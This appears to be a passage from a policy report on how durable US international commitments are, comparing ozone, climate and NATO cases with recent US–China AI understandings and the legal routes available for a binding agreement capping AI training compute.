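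In 1990, Congress wrote the Montreal Protocol's limits into a title of the Clean Air Act that has remained in force through six changes of president. The title lists the chemicals and sets dates for ending their production. If the act and the treaty conflict, the stricter rule applies. The EPA can bring the dates forward on its own, but a president who wanted to push them back would need a new law and, in practice, 60 senators to end debate on it.

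Congress never passed a cap on carbon dioxide, so Obama and Biden relied on regulations. Most of these depended on the EPA's 2009 endangerment finding, a formal determination that greenhouse gases from motor vehicles contribute to pollution that endangers public health and welfare. PBS's *Groups sue Trump's EPA over repeal of rule that supported climate protections* describes the finding as the legal basis for nearly all climate rules under the Clean Air Act.

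The EPA proposed repealing the finding in July 2025 and completed the repeal on 12 February 2026, when it also repealed every federal greenhouse gas standard for motor vehicles. Both changes took effect on 20 April, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Repealing rules that two presidents had built up over 16 years took the administration less than seven months from proposal to completion and required no vote in Congress.

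Courts may still reverse the repeal. Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026) describes two waves of lawsuits. E&E News reported in *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts* that states, health and environmental groups and some industry groups had filed petitions by the deadline. The environmental groups also asked the court to wait 90 days so that the EPA could reconsider, saying the agency had relied on modelling that the public had no chance to comment on. Davis Polk expects the case to reach the Supreme Court.

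If the EPA wins, a future president's options will depend on the court's reasoning. If judges decide only that an agency may reverse its own finding, the next administration can adopt a new one. If they decide that the Clean Air Act never gave the EPA this authority, only Congress can grant it. *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026), an analysis by Harvard's environmental and energy law programme (EELP), expects the EPA's legal arguments to be vulnerable. It notes that Congress never rejected the authority the agency claimed in 2009 and later passed laws that built on it. But if the EPA's arguments succeed, Trump's repeal could last much longer than Obama's finding did.

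The same administration has also partly loosened the rules on HFCs. According to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Extends Compliance Deadlines and Weakens Coverage for HFC Regulations*, the AIM Act of 2020 gave the EPA three programmes: cutting the total production and consumption of HFCs, managing the chemicals already in use, and restricting them in particular kinds of equipment.

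Congress itself set the total cuts. Production and consumption of HFCs had to be 40 percent below the baseline from 2024, and must be 70 percent below it from 2029 and 85 percent from 2036. Congress gave the EPA discretion over equipment, and the agency notes in the summary of its new rule, *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026), that it may restrict a use "fully, partially, or on a graduated schedule".

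The administration used that discretion to relax a 2023 rule on equipment. The EPA proposed the change in October 2025 and finalized it on 21 May 2026. Supermarket refrigeration, cold storage warehouses and some semiconductor manufacturing equipment got later deadlines or looser requirements. The agency also dropped a deadline for installing air conditioners that use R-410A, a common refrigerant containing HFCs, according to Contracting Business' *EPA Revises Refrigerant Rules, Ends R-410A Installation Deadline*. In a fact sheet, the EPA called the old deadlines "burdensome and unrealistic".

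The total supply of HFCs is still shrinking on the act's schedule. The Kigali Amendment limits a country's total production and consumption, so the looser equipment rule doesn't in itself put the United States in breach. In mid-2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to the EPA's powers, which left in place a ruling that upheld how the agency was carrying out the act (Kurt, 2026, *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*).

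Statutes can be repealed too. In July 2025 Republicans repealed many of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy tax credits through the same budget procedure that Democrats had used to pass it, and both times the vice president broke a tie in the Senate. A law that one party passes by a bare majority is nearly as vulnerable to the next election as a regulation. Members of both parties voted for the ozone title and the AIM Act, and both laws are hard to repeal through the budget procedure because they regulate chemicals rather than set taxes or spending.

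### The companies that have to comply

The new HFC rule divided the industry. Several industry groups had petitioned or sued the EPA to loosen the 2023 rule, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Finalizes Targeted Relief from HFC Technology Transitions Rule*. But American manufacturers objected to the delay for grocery refrigerators, and Chemnick (2026), in *EPA’s HFC delay tests Trump’s made in America agenda*, reported a backlash. Refrigeration distributors complained that the change would increase demand for HFCs while the AIM Act was cutting supply.

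On 25 June 2026 the distributors' association HARDI announced that it and two contractors' groups were suing over parts of the rule (HARDI, 2026). State attorneys general and the Natural Resources Defense Council have also sued, according to *EPA Faces New Lawsuits Over HFC Refrigerant Rule Rollback* (Gray, 2026).

Companies' views on a rule depend largely on what they have already spent. A manufacturer that has converted its factory to a new refrigerant loses sales if customers can keep buying the old kind, while one that hasn't yet replaced its equipment saves money if the rule is delayed. Support for a limit should therefore grow once most of an industry has paid to comply, but it may be weak in the first years, when a new president could most easily reverse course.

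Public statements of support are less useful. In 2017 Apple, Google, ExxonMobil and other large companies urged Trump to stay in the Paris Agreement, but he announced the exit anyway. The agreement imposed no duties on these companies, and few of them stood to lose sales if the United States left.

The HFC companies can also get into court, which the climate treaties' supporters have struggled to do. A distributor can point to a financial loss from an EPA rule and to the words of the AIM Act. After Trump gave notice under the UNFCCC, nobody had a comparable loss or a statute to cite. But business support is not always enough to protect a policy. Wind, solar and electric car companies had invested billions of dollars counting on the clean energy tax credits, and Congress still cut the credits back.

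### Locking the exit by law

In December 2023 Congress passed the first law that forbids a president to leave a particular treaty without congressional approval. Under the U.S. Code's *Limitation on withdrawal from the North Atlantic Treaty Organization*, the president "shall not suspend, terminate, denounce, or withdraw" from NATO's founding treaty unless two-thirds of the senators present agree or Congress passes an act. The provision, usually known as section 1250A after its place in the annual defence bill, also bars federal spending on an unapproved withdrawal and requires the president to notify the foreign affairs committees at least 180 days beforehand.

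Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, and Marco Rubio, a Florida Republican, sponsored the measure. Executive Functions' *Can Trump Defy Congress and Pull Out of the North Atlantic Treaty?* quotes Rubio as saying it would ensure that "no U.S. President can withdraw from NATO" without the Senate's consent. Rubio became Trump's secretary of state in January 2025.

The Justice Department concluded in 2020 that Congress cannot restrict a president's decision to leave a treaty. It has not withdrawn that opinion, so its lawyers could advise a president to ignore section 1250A, as Trump ignored the 120-day rule.

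Congress wrote the provision with a lawsuit in mind, according to Lawfare. No earlier challenger to a treaty withdrawal could cite a law that prohibited it. The Congressional Research Service thinks the provision would help a challenger in two ways. First, judges would be less likely to dismiss the case as a political question, because the president would be defying a statute, as in *Zivotofsky*. Second, judges who did decide the case would probably apply a test that Justice Robert Jackson set out in 1952. Under that test, a president who acts against a statute can win only if the Constitution gives him exclusive power over the matter, and courts examine such claims with caution.

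Finding someone with standing to sue would still be hard. An early version of the law that passed the Senate set up a process for authorising a lawsuit on behalf of either house, but the final law left it out. A house of Congress could probably still sue if a majority voted to. The Congressional Research Service also suggests that a company might claim an injury if it relied on the simplified export or procurement rules for NATO countries.

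Trump has come close to testing the law. In April 2026 he told reporters that he was "absolutely" considering leaving NATO because its members had not helped the United States reopen the Strait of Hormuz (Council on Foreign Relations, *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?*, 2026). He did not give notice of withdrawal. That September a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced the NATO Shield Act, which would end any attempt to withdraw after 30 days unless Congress approved it, and would speed up court review. Senior officials said there were "no plans" to leave (Raufoglu, *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill*, 2026). By 25 November Trump had met NATO's secretary general in Florida, and NATO's *Joint statement* (2026) called it an "outstanding meeting".

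The United States is still in NATO, but no one can say how much section 1250A contributed. Trump might have stayed because many in his own party supported the alliance, or because a threat to leave was useful in bargaining. The provision also protects only membership, so a president could stay in the alliance while moving troops out of Europe or refusing to help an ally under attack.

Congress could pass a similar law for another treaty, but it would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. NATO had strong support in both parties, whereas a treaty that one party wanted to leave would be less likely to get this protection, even though it would need it more. Senators could instead write the restriction into the resolution of ratification, while the president still needs their votes. The Justice Department would probably object to that as well.

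### Whether other governments believe American promises

Foreign governments can see that American commitments change with elections, and this could make them offer less in return. Most of the direct evidence comes from surveys about military alliances.

Myrick (2022), in *The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy*, tested the idea on 2,000 British adults. She prompted some of them to think about US political polarisation before asking about relations between the two countries. Those respondents viewed the relationship more negatively. The effect was stronger on questions about America's long-term reputation than on questions about immediate security. Britons seemed to trust the United States more to meet its current obligations than to be a good partner in the long run. Myrick, in *Featured Graduate Student Research*, describes a second experiment with 150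 members of the British Parliament, who are closer to foreign policymakers.

Webley-Brown and Sukin (2025) ran an experiment in several countries to test how the president's party, party stereotypes, polarisation and divided government affected people's trust in the United States to protect its allies with nuclear weapons. Stereotypes about the two parties made little difference. The Peace Research Center Prague's *New cross-national survey data*, which reports on the published version, says the main finding was that polarisation among the public reduced trust, whichever party held the White House or Congress. If so, electing a president who favours international agreements would not by itself restore that trust.

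The surveys measure how people react to a reminder about American politics, not whether governments conceded less in an actual negotiation. Diplomats already knew about the divisions in Washington. Britain is also an unusually close ally, so responses there may not be typical of other countries.

There is little evidence that other governments insist on a Senate vote as a guarantee. Swaine checked three cases that Nyarko had cited as examples. In two of them, both arms control negotiations with Moscow, the demand for a treaty came from American senators. Only the Philippines, in talks over US military bases, wanted the Senate's approval, and the United States resisted. Other governments seem to care more about whether an agreement is binding than about who approves it in Washington.

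### The cases side by side

For comparison, the table also includes NAFTA, which both houses of Congress approved, and the nonbinding nuclear agreement with Iran. The years run from the date each agreement took effect for the United States or, for the Iran agreement, from the date it was concluded.

| Agreement | US legal form | Senate vote | US law carrying out its limits | Years kept | How it ended |
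|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Atlantic Treaty | Article II treaty | 82–13, 1949 | None, but a 2023 law restricts leaving | 77 | Still in force |
| ABM Treaty | Article II treaty | 88–2, 1972 | None | Almost 30 | Bush withdrew in 2002 |
| INF Treaty | Article II treaty | 93–5, 1988 | None | 31 | Trump withdrew in 2019 |
| Montreal Protocol | Article II treaty | 83–0, 1988 | Clean Air Act, 1990 | Almost 38 | Still in force |
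| UNFCCC | Article II treaty | Unanimous, 1992 | None; regulations only | Almost 33 by February 2027 | Trump gave notice in 2026 |
| Open Skies | Article II treaty | Approved in 1993 | None | Almost 19 | Trump withdrew in 2020 |
| NAFTA | Congressional-executive agreement | 61–38, 1993 | Implementing act, 1993 | 26 | A new agreement replaced it in 2020 |
| Iran nuclear agreement | Nonbinding commitment | None on approval | None | Less than 3 | Trump abandoned it in 2018 |
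| Paris Agreement | Executive agreement | None | None; regulations only | Almost 9, in two periods | Trump withdrew in 2020 and 2026 |
| Kigali Amendment | Article II treaty | 69–27, 2022 | AIM Act, 2020 | Almost 4 | Still in force |

Across the ten cases, presidents decided to leave four treaties that the Senate had approved by large margins or without recorded opposition, so strong Senate support doesn't guarantee that a commitment will last. No president has simply withdrawn from any of the three agreements whose limits Congress wrote into statute. NATO has lasted longest without such a law, so one isn't always necessary.

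It is much harder to say which protection matters most. Kigali amends the Montreal Protocol and affects many of the same companies, so the two are nearly a single case. Both had a statute and business support, so the table can't separate the effects of these protections. A limit that Congress enacted over the affected industry's objections would better test the effect of a statute alone. Selection is also a problem here, because Congress tends to write laws for agreements that already have wide support.

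Trump was also responsible for six of the seven withdrawals in the table. That count includes Paris twice and the UNFCCC, which the country has yet to leave. The pattern may therefore reflect one president's priorities more than a general weakness of treaties. Kigali has also faced only one unsympathetic administration, which still has two years left.

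## What the United States has agreed on AI so far

The international AI commitments that the United States has put into effect all appear to be nonbinding, so a new president could drop them at once, without the waiting periods that delayed Donald Trump's exits from the Paris Agreement. The United States has signed one binding AI treaty, the Council of Europe's convention, but does not seem to have ratified it. No president appears to have sent that treaty or any other AI agreement to the Senate.

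### One treaty and several declarations

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024, and the Biden administration signed it on the first day. Countries that join must ensure that public authorities use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They can largely decide for themselves how to deal with risks from private companies, which American negotiators had pressed for. The convention does not cover national defence.

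A country that has signed a treaty but not ratified it is supposed to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A president can end that duty with a letter, as George W. Bush did in 2002 for the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. If a later president ratified the AI convention, leaving would require written notice and take a little over three months.

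The other multilateral texts are political declarations. The Biden administration and China both joined the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023, and the administration joined the Seoul Declaration in May 2024. It also led a declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which dozens of countries endorsed.

Trump's second administration has been more selective. It refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. A year later, it declined to join 35 countries that endorsed a text on military AI at a conference in Spain, as did China. But later that month it joined the declaration of the New Delhi AI summit, which contained no concrete obligations. Trump's first administration had also endorsed the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development in 2019. So presidents of both parties have accepted general statements about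 AI, and Congress voted on none of them.

### Nuclear weapons, November 2024

Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government published its own account of the meeting, with nearly the same wording on this point, but the two leaders did not sign a joint document.

The promise required little change from the United States, because the Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review had already committed it to keeping a human "in the loop" for such decisions. The month after the promise, Congress put a similar principle into the annual defence act as a statement of US policy. Congress was not approving the understanding with China, but the law would remain if a president repudiated what Biden had said. It would be a weak constraint, because it has no obvious means of enforcement.

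A new president could end the commitment by announcing a different policy, or could ignore it without announcing anything.

### The dialogue and the incident channel, September 2026

Biden's officials held one formal round of AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024. Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation when they met in Beijing two years later, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Officials then planned to hold the first AI dialogue under Trump before Xi's state visit to Washington that September.

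Pressure for an agreement grew in the weeks before the visit. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and Elon Musk called for stricter regulation of the most advanced AI, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that such regulation would require cooperation with China. Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China catch up. Officially backed Chinese media accused Amodei of fearmongering to help the United States.

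The two governments nevertheless found something to agree on. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced shortly before the visit that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, as reported in the Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). After the summit, each side published its own list of results. The American list is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and the Chinese one is in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The passages on AI match closely, with a few differences:

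| Point | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreed to establish a communication channel | Agreed to establish a communication channel |

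The most visible difference between the U.S. and Chinese accounts is the name for the technology. The White House reported that the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), while China's text uses "AI" throughout. The difference probably has no practical effect, since "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred word for AI. But lawyers would have to settle the term in a binding agreement, because most researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people.

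A bigger problem is how little the two texts contain. Neither defines an incident, and Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which events would be serious enough for the channel, or what each government would tell the other. The channel is usually compared to the Cold War hotline, but the memorandum Washington and Moscow signed to set up that line in 1963 had an annex specifying the circuits, their route through European capitals and the equipment at each end. The hotline needed no Senate vote to start, and later presidents kept and upgraded it. An arrangement that requires little of both sides and helps them in a crisis may last without formal approval, which is a reason to take the AI channel seriously if officials fill in the details.

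*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written just before the White House published its list, described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. The published lists don't change that. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

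The dialogue and the channel are best classed as nonbinding commitments. Neither text contains the usual parts of a binding agreement, such as signatures, a date of entry into force or a withdrawal clause. A new president could end the dialogue by not scheduling another meeting, and the channel by not staffing it.

Congress had no vote on either, but it may be able to demand more information, because the Case-Zablocki Act now covers significant nonbinding instruments. The administration might reply that an item on a fact sheet is not an "instrument". The Chinese text also mentions a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries. That memorandum would probably fall under the act's exemption for the Defense Department.

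### Human control of military AI, November 2026

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he hoped the two countries would use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The newspaper also reported that when Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

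Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He called the agreement one of the major achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

China's account of the meeting doesn't record such an agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urges the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". His appeal covers AI in general and doesn't mention weapons or armed forces. The account does use the words "the two sides agreed" about an action plan for the wider relationship.

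The omission does not prove that Bessent was wrong, since Xi may have accepted the idea in conversation without wanting to publish it. But anyone who later accuses China of breaking the 2026 understanding will have much less evidence to cite than they would for the 2024 nuclear promise, which both governments put in writing.

Bessent's wording also leaves the scope unclear. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A rule covering any military decision would seem to restrict ship defences that automatically fire on incoming missiles, while one covering only major operations would allow those defences and many autonomous drones. By late November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's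 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

Trump and Xi had a chance to put an agreement on AI in writing that day, since they issued a joint peace declaration with Vladimir Putin. The summary of the declaration in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) covers UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war, but not AI. Trump and Xi may have another chance in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

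Trump also rejected global AI regulation at the Shenzhen talks, warning that it could hamper innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). His administration seems willing to promise human control and to exchange warnings with China, but not to accept limits on what American companies can build.

### What it would take to end each commitment

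| Commitment | US position | Legal form | Part played by Congress | How a new president could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley and Seoul declarations, 2023–2024 | Joined | Nonbinding | None | Ignore or disown them |
| Declaration on military use of AI, 2023 | Led and endorsed | Nonbinding | None | Withdraw the endorsement |
| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | Signed, apparently not ratified | Treaty, binding only after ratification | None so far | Notify the Council of Europe that the US will not join |
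| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Agreed | Nonbinding, in separate published accounts | None on the statement; a similar policy in a 2024 law | Announce a different policy; the law would remain |
| Paris AI summit declaration, 2025 | Declined | Nonbinding | None | – |
| Declaration on military AI in Spain, 2026 | Declined | Nonbinding | None | – |
| New Delhi AI summit declaration, 2026 | Joined | Nonbinding | None | Ignore or disown it |
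| US–China AI dialogue, September 2026 | Agreed | Nonbinding, in separate published lists | None | Stop holding meetings |
| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | Agreed | Nonbinding, in separate published lists | None | Stop staffing it |
| Trump–Xi understanding on military AI, November 2026 | Agreed, according to Bessent | Nonbinding and apparently oral | None | Do nothing |

None of these commitments has the protections that kept the United States in the Montreal Protocol. No statute carries out the understandings with China, and no company loses sales if they lapse.

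### Seventeen Democrats ask for an agreement

The day before Trump and Xi were due to hold their September summit, 17 senators, all Democrats, wrote to Trump about it. They included Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee. The committee Democrats' press release, *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, describes the letter as a call for a formal agreement on the development, testing and use of the most advanced models.

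The senators wanted the talks to cover standards for development and testing, monitoring of models, human control of autonomous systems, and technical means of verifying that each side keeps its commitments. That agenda is much broader than an incident channel. In the passages the committee published, they supported Trump's plan to talk to Xi but did not ask for a treaty or a Senate vote.

The letter shows that a group of Democrats wants an agreement, but it is weaker evidence that Republicans are against one. About two-thirds of the Democratic caucus, which had 47 members at the time, did not sign either. Senators often circulate such letters within one party, and some may have missed this one or disliked its wording.

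### A 99–1 vote that settled little

The Senate's best-known vote on AI crossed party lines. In 2025 the House included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws in Trump's main tax and spending bill. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, rewrote the provision so that states regulating AI would risk losing some federal money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a compromise with Cruz, then gave up on it and moved to delete the provision. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting no.

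As with the 95–0 climate vote of 1997, senators who voted the same way disagreed about a good deal. Cruz himself voted to delete the provision once it was clearly going to lose, but he continued to favour light regulation. Some senators wanted to protect children or musicians, and others objected to Washington overriding the states. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so the Republican Party had not settled the question.

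The vote also has little to do with treaties, because a senator can want Tennessee to regulate AI and still oppose giving China any say in how Americans develop it.

Other bills have drawn support from both parties. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, sponsored by Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including those made with AI. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed that developers submit their most advanced systems to the Energy Department for testing. In October 2025 the Senate passed a defence bill with a provision by Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat. The provision would have made chip companies serve American buyers before selling advanced chips to China, but negotiators dropped it from the final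 law. In January 2026 members of both parties on the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to approve a bill that would let Congress block some chip sales to China.

In these examples, Republicans and Democrats cooperated on regulating AI companies, which they rarely do on climate. But they also cooperated on restricting China, the country that any serious AI agreement would have to include.

### What Republican senators want

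Republican senators have a clearer record on domestic AI rules and on China than on an international AI agreement, so any account of their likely positions on such an agreement is partly inference.

Senators who support regulating AI may not support an international agreement on it. Hawley has been among the Republicans most willing to regulate AI companies, but in January 2025 he introduced a bill to ban Americans from doing AI research with Chinese institutions. Depending on how courts read it, a law like that might complicate the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described. A senator with Hawley's views could vote for mandatory testing at home and still reject a treaty that required sharing the results with China.

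Cruz takes the opposite position on regulation. In September 2025 he proposed letting AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal rules, arguing that the United States should not copy Europe's approach if it wants to stay ahead of China. He would have reason to oppose an agreement even if China fully complied, because it would restrict American companies.

Other Republicans have taken the most extreme risks seriously. In April 2024 Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas joined two members of the Democratic caucus in proposing federal oversight of the most powerful models, to keep them from being used in biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear attacks. Todd Young of Indiana helped lead a bipartisan working group on AI that published its recommendations the next month. Romney has left the Senate, but Moran and Young are two of the eight Republicans in the next Senate who voted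 for the Kigali Amendment. They may be the obvious senators for a president to consult first, although nothing in this record commits either of them to support a treaty with China.

The main Republican objection would probably be that China might cheat while American companies complied. According to AsiaOne, Bessent made a related argument after the Shenzhen meeting when he said that keeping the technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. On this view, a slowdown that China evaded would be worse than no agreement. The 17 Democrats tried to address the problem by asking for technical verification, but the objection will remain strong until governments can show that such verification works.

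A Republican president could probably win over some of these senators more easily than a Democrat could, since people tend to favour their own party's proposals. Trump has already made it somewhat easier for Republicans to support talks with Xi and human control of weapons, but not to support binding limits on development.

### Voters agree for now

Republican and Democratic voters are far apart on climate, but not yet on AI. In a Pew survey published in November 2025, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

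The parties did differ in how much they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. In the AI survey, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats had at least some trust. Part of that gap may reflect which party held the White House. Senators also can't infer from a general question about concern how voters would react to an agreement with China.

This agreement between Republican and Democratic voters may not last, because they also gave similar answers about global warming as late as 1997. Senators have not yet divided by party on AI as they have on climate, but they have also never had to vote on an international limit on AI.

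## Choosing a legal form for a binding AI agreement

Suppose Donald Trump and Xi Jinping sign a binding agreement in 2027 that limits how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI model. Trump would first have to change his mind, since he rejected global AI regulation in November 2026. The agreement's backers would then have less than two years to win approval in Congress and support from companies before a new American president takes office on 20 January 2029.

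The fullest draft of such an agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. In this draft, the United States and China start the agreement and other countries join later.

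### What the agreement would limit

The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, known as floating-point operations or FLOP.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²² FLOP but under these ceilings | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
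| Below 10²² FLOP | Unrestricted |

When MIRI proposed its upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for training a model, developers had already passed it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit by mid-2025. The proposal would let people keep using those models but ban training new ones on that scale.

To enforce the ceilings, governments would track chips. Anyone who owns a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to move it to a monitored facility within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small owner could not easily break the ban in secret. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because such methods would let developers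 train more capable models with the same amount of computation.

### Four ways to approve it

MIRI's draft doesn't settle which US legal form the agreement would take. The estimates in this table extrapolate from the ozone, climate and arms control cases.

| Route | Votes needed | Likely delay after signing | How a president could end it in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | 67 senators if all vote, plus a statute to bind companies | Six months to several years | Give notice alone; the statute stays until Congress repeals it |
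| Congressional-executive agreement | A House majority and 60 senators to end debate | Four months to a year | Give notice alone, unless the act forbids it; the act's limits can stay |
| Executive agreement or nonbinding commitment | None | None | Give notice, or just announce a new policy |
| Statute first, treaty afterwards | A House majority and 60 senators, then 67 senators | Two years or more for both | Give notice alone; the statute stays until Congress repeals it |

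**Article II treaty.** If the whole Democratic caucus of 56 supported the treaty, Trump would need 11 Republicans. Seventeen Democrats have already asked for something close to such a treaty. Their letter to Trump before his September 2026 summit with Xi also urged him to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced AI, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). Trump could probably win more Republicans than a Democratic president could, though he might lose Democrats who distrust him.

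The Montreal Protocol took six months from signing to Senate consent. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer match for an AI treaty, because it opened private factories to international inspectors. The United States signed it in January 1993, the Senate approved it 74–26 in April 1997, and Congress passed the implementing law in 1998. On that timetable, an AI treaty signed in 2027 would not yet have had a Senate vote when the next president took office. It would remain before the Senate, but the new president could refuse to ratify it.

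The best argument for seeking Senate approval is Daniel Bodansky's point about the Paris Agreement, that formal approval makes withdrawal less likely because it suggests broad political support. An AI treaty that won 67 votes would have supporters in both parties, so a president elected in 2028 who wanted to withdraw would have to overrule some members of their own party.

**Congressional-executive agreement.** No American law caps the computing power used to train AI, so a treaty that set a cap would still need a statute before the government could punish a company for exceeding it. The treaty would need 67 senators and the statute would usually need 60. With a congressional-executive agreement, one bill could approve the agreement and enact the cap, and it would need only four Republican senators if the whole Democratic caucus supported it. This is the main attraction of Nigel Purvis's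 2008 proposal to handle climate agreements like trade agreements, and it applies at least as well to AI.

In 1972 Congress approved an arms agreement this way, passing a joint resolution four months after Richard Nixon signed the interim agreement that froze American and Soviet missile launchers. Senators might still insist on a treaty to protect their special role in approving treaties. The bill would also expire if it had not passed by the time the old Congress ended in the first days of January 2029.

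Trump could start on an executive agreement or a nonbinding commitment at once, and some people who want a binding agreement would begin there too. MIRI's *Summary* describes a path on which the two governments first make joint promises and exchange information, and only then negotiate limits on training.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomes dialogue with China but would go no further. It warns in *AI Dialogue with China* that binding constraints can hurt the countries that honour them and help those that do not. That is a serious objection to an agreement without inspections, but it has less force against the MIRI draft, which would let each government inspect the other's data centres.

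However, a president acting alone could not impose the training limits. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order only made companies report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times MIRI's ceiling, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. A company that lost billions of dollars to an outright ban would have strong reason to sue, and it would probably win unless Congress had authorised the ban.

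**Passing a statute first and a treaty afterwards** worked for supporters of the Kigali Amendment. The nearest AI equivalent is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced in September 2026. It would ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development until a new federal regulator has rules in place. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the bill would also direct the government to work with other countries to prevent superintelligence, and that its level of support was unclear. In March, Sanders had introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes safeguards.

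The case for going first is that the United States would already be complying when it asked China to join, and senators voting on the treaty would face no new domestic costs. But the HFC law passed because American manufacturers wanted it. A cap on American AI training that took effect before China accepted one would have little industry support. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said in early 2026 that they would favour slowing down if other countries did the same.

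Congress could meet that condition by writing a cap that takes effect only once China has accepted an equal one and inspectors have confirmed it. Section 115 of the Clean Air Act already contains a rule of this kind. But if the cap lapses whenever the agreement does, the next president could end both by sending a withdrawal letter. Congress could reduce that risk by keeping the cap in force after a withdrawal until both houses vote to lift it, but companies would then fear being bound by a cap when their Chinese competitors were not.

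For an agreement signed in 2027, a single bill that approves the agreement and caps training looks like the best of the four legal forms. It needs fewer Senate votes than a treaty, could pass before January 2029, and would remain law even if the president withdrew from the agreement.

### Byrd and Hagel's two conditions

The 1997 resolution applied only to climate agreements, but senators would probably ask the same two questions about an AI agreement: whether China has equal duties and how much the agreement would hurt the American economy.

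The MIRI draft easily meets the condition on equal duties, even on Trent Lott's view, the strictest in 1997, because it gives China no exemption. China would have the same ceilings, the same 120 days to move its chips and the same inspections as the United States.

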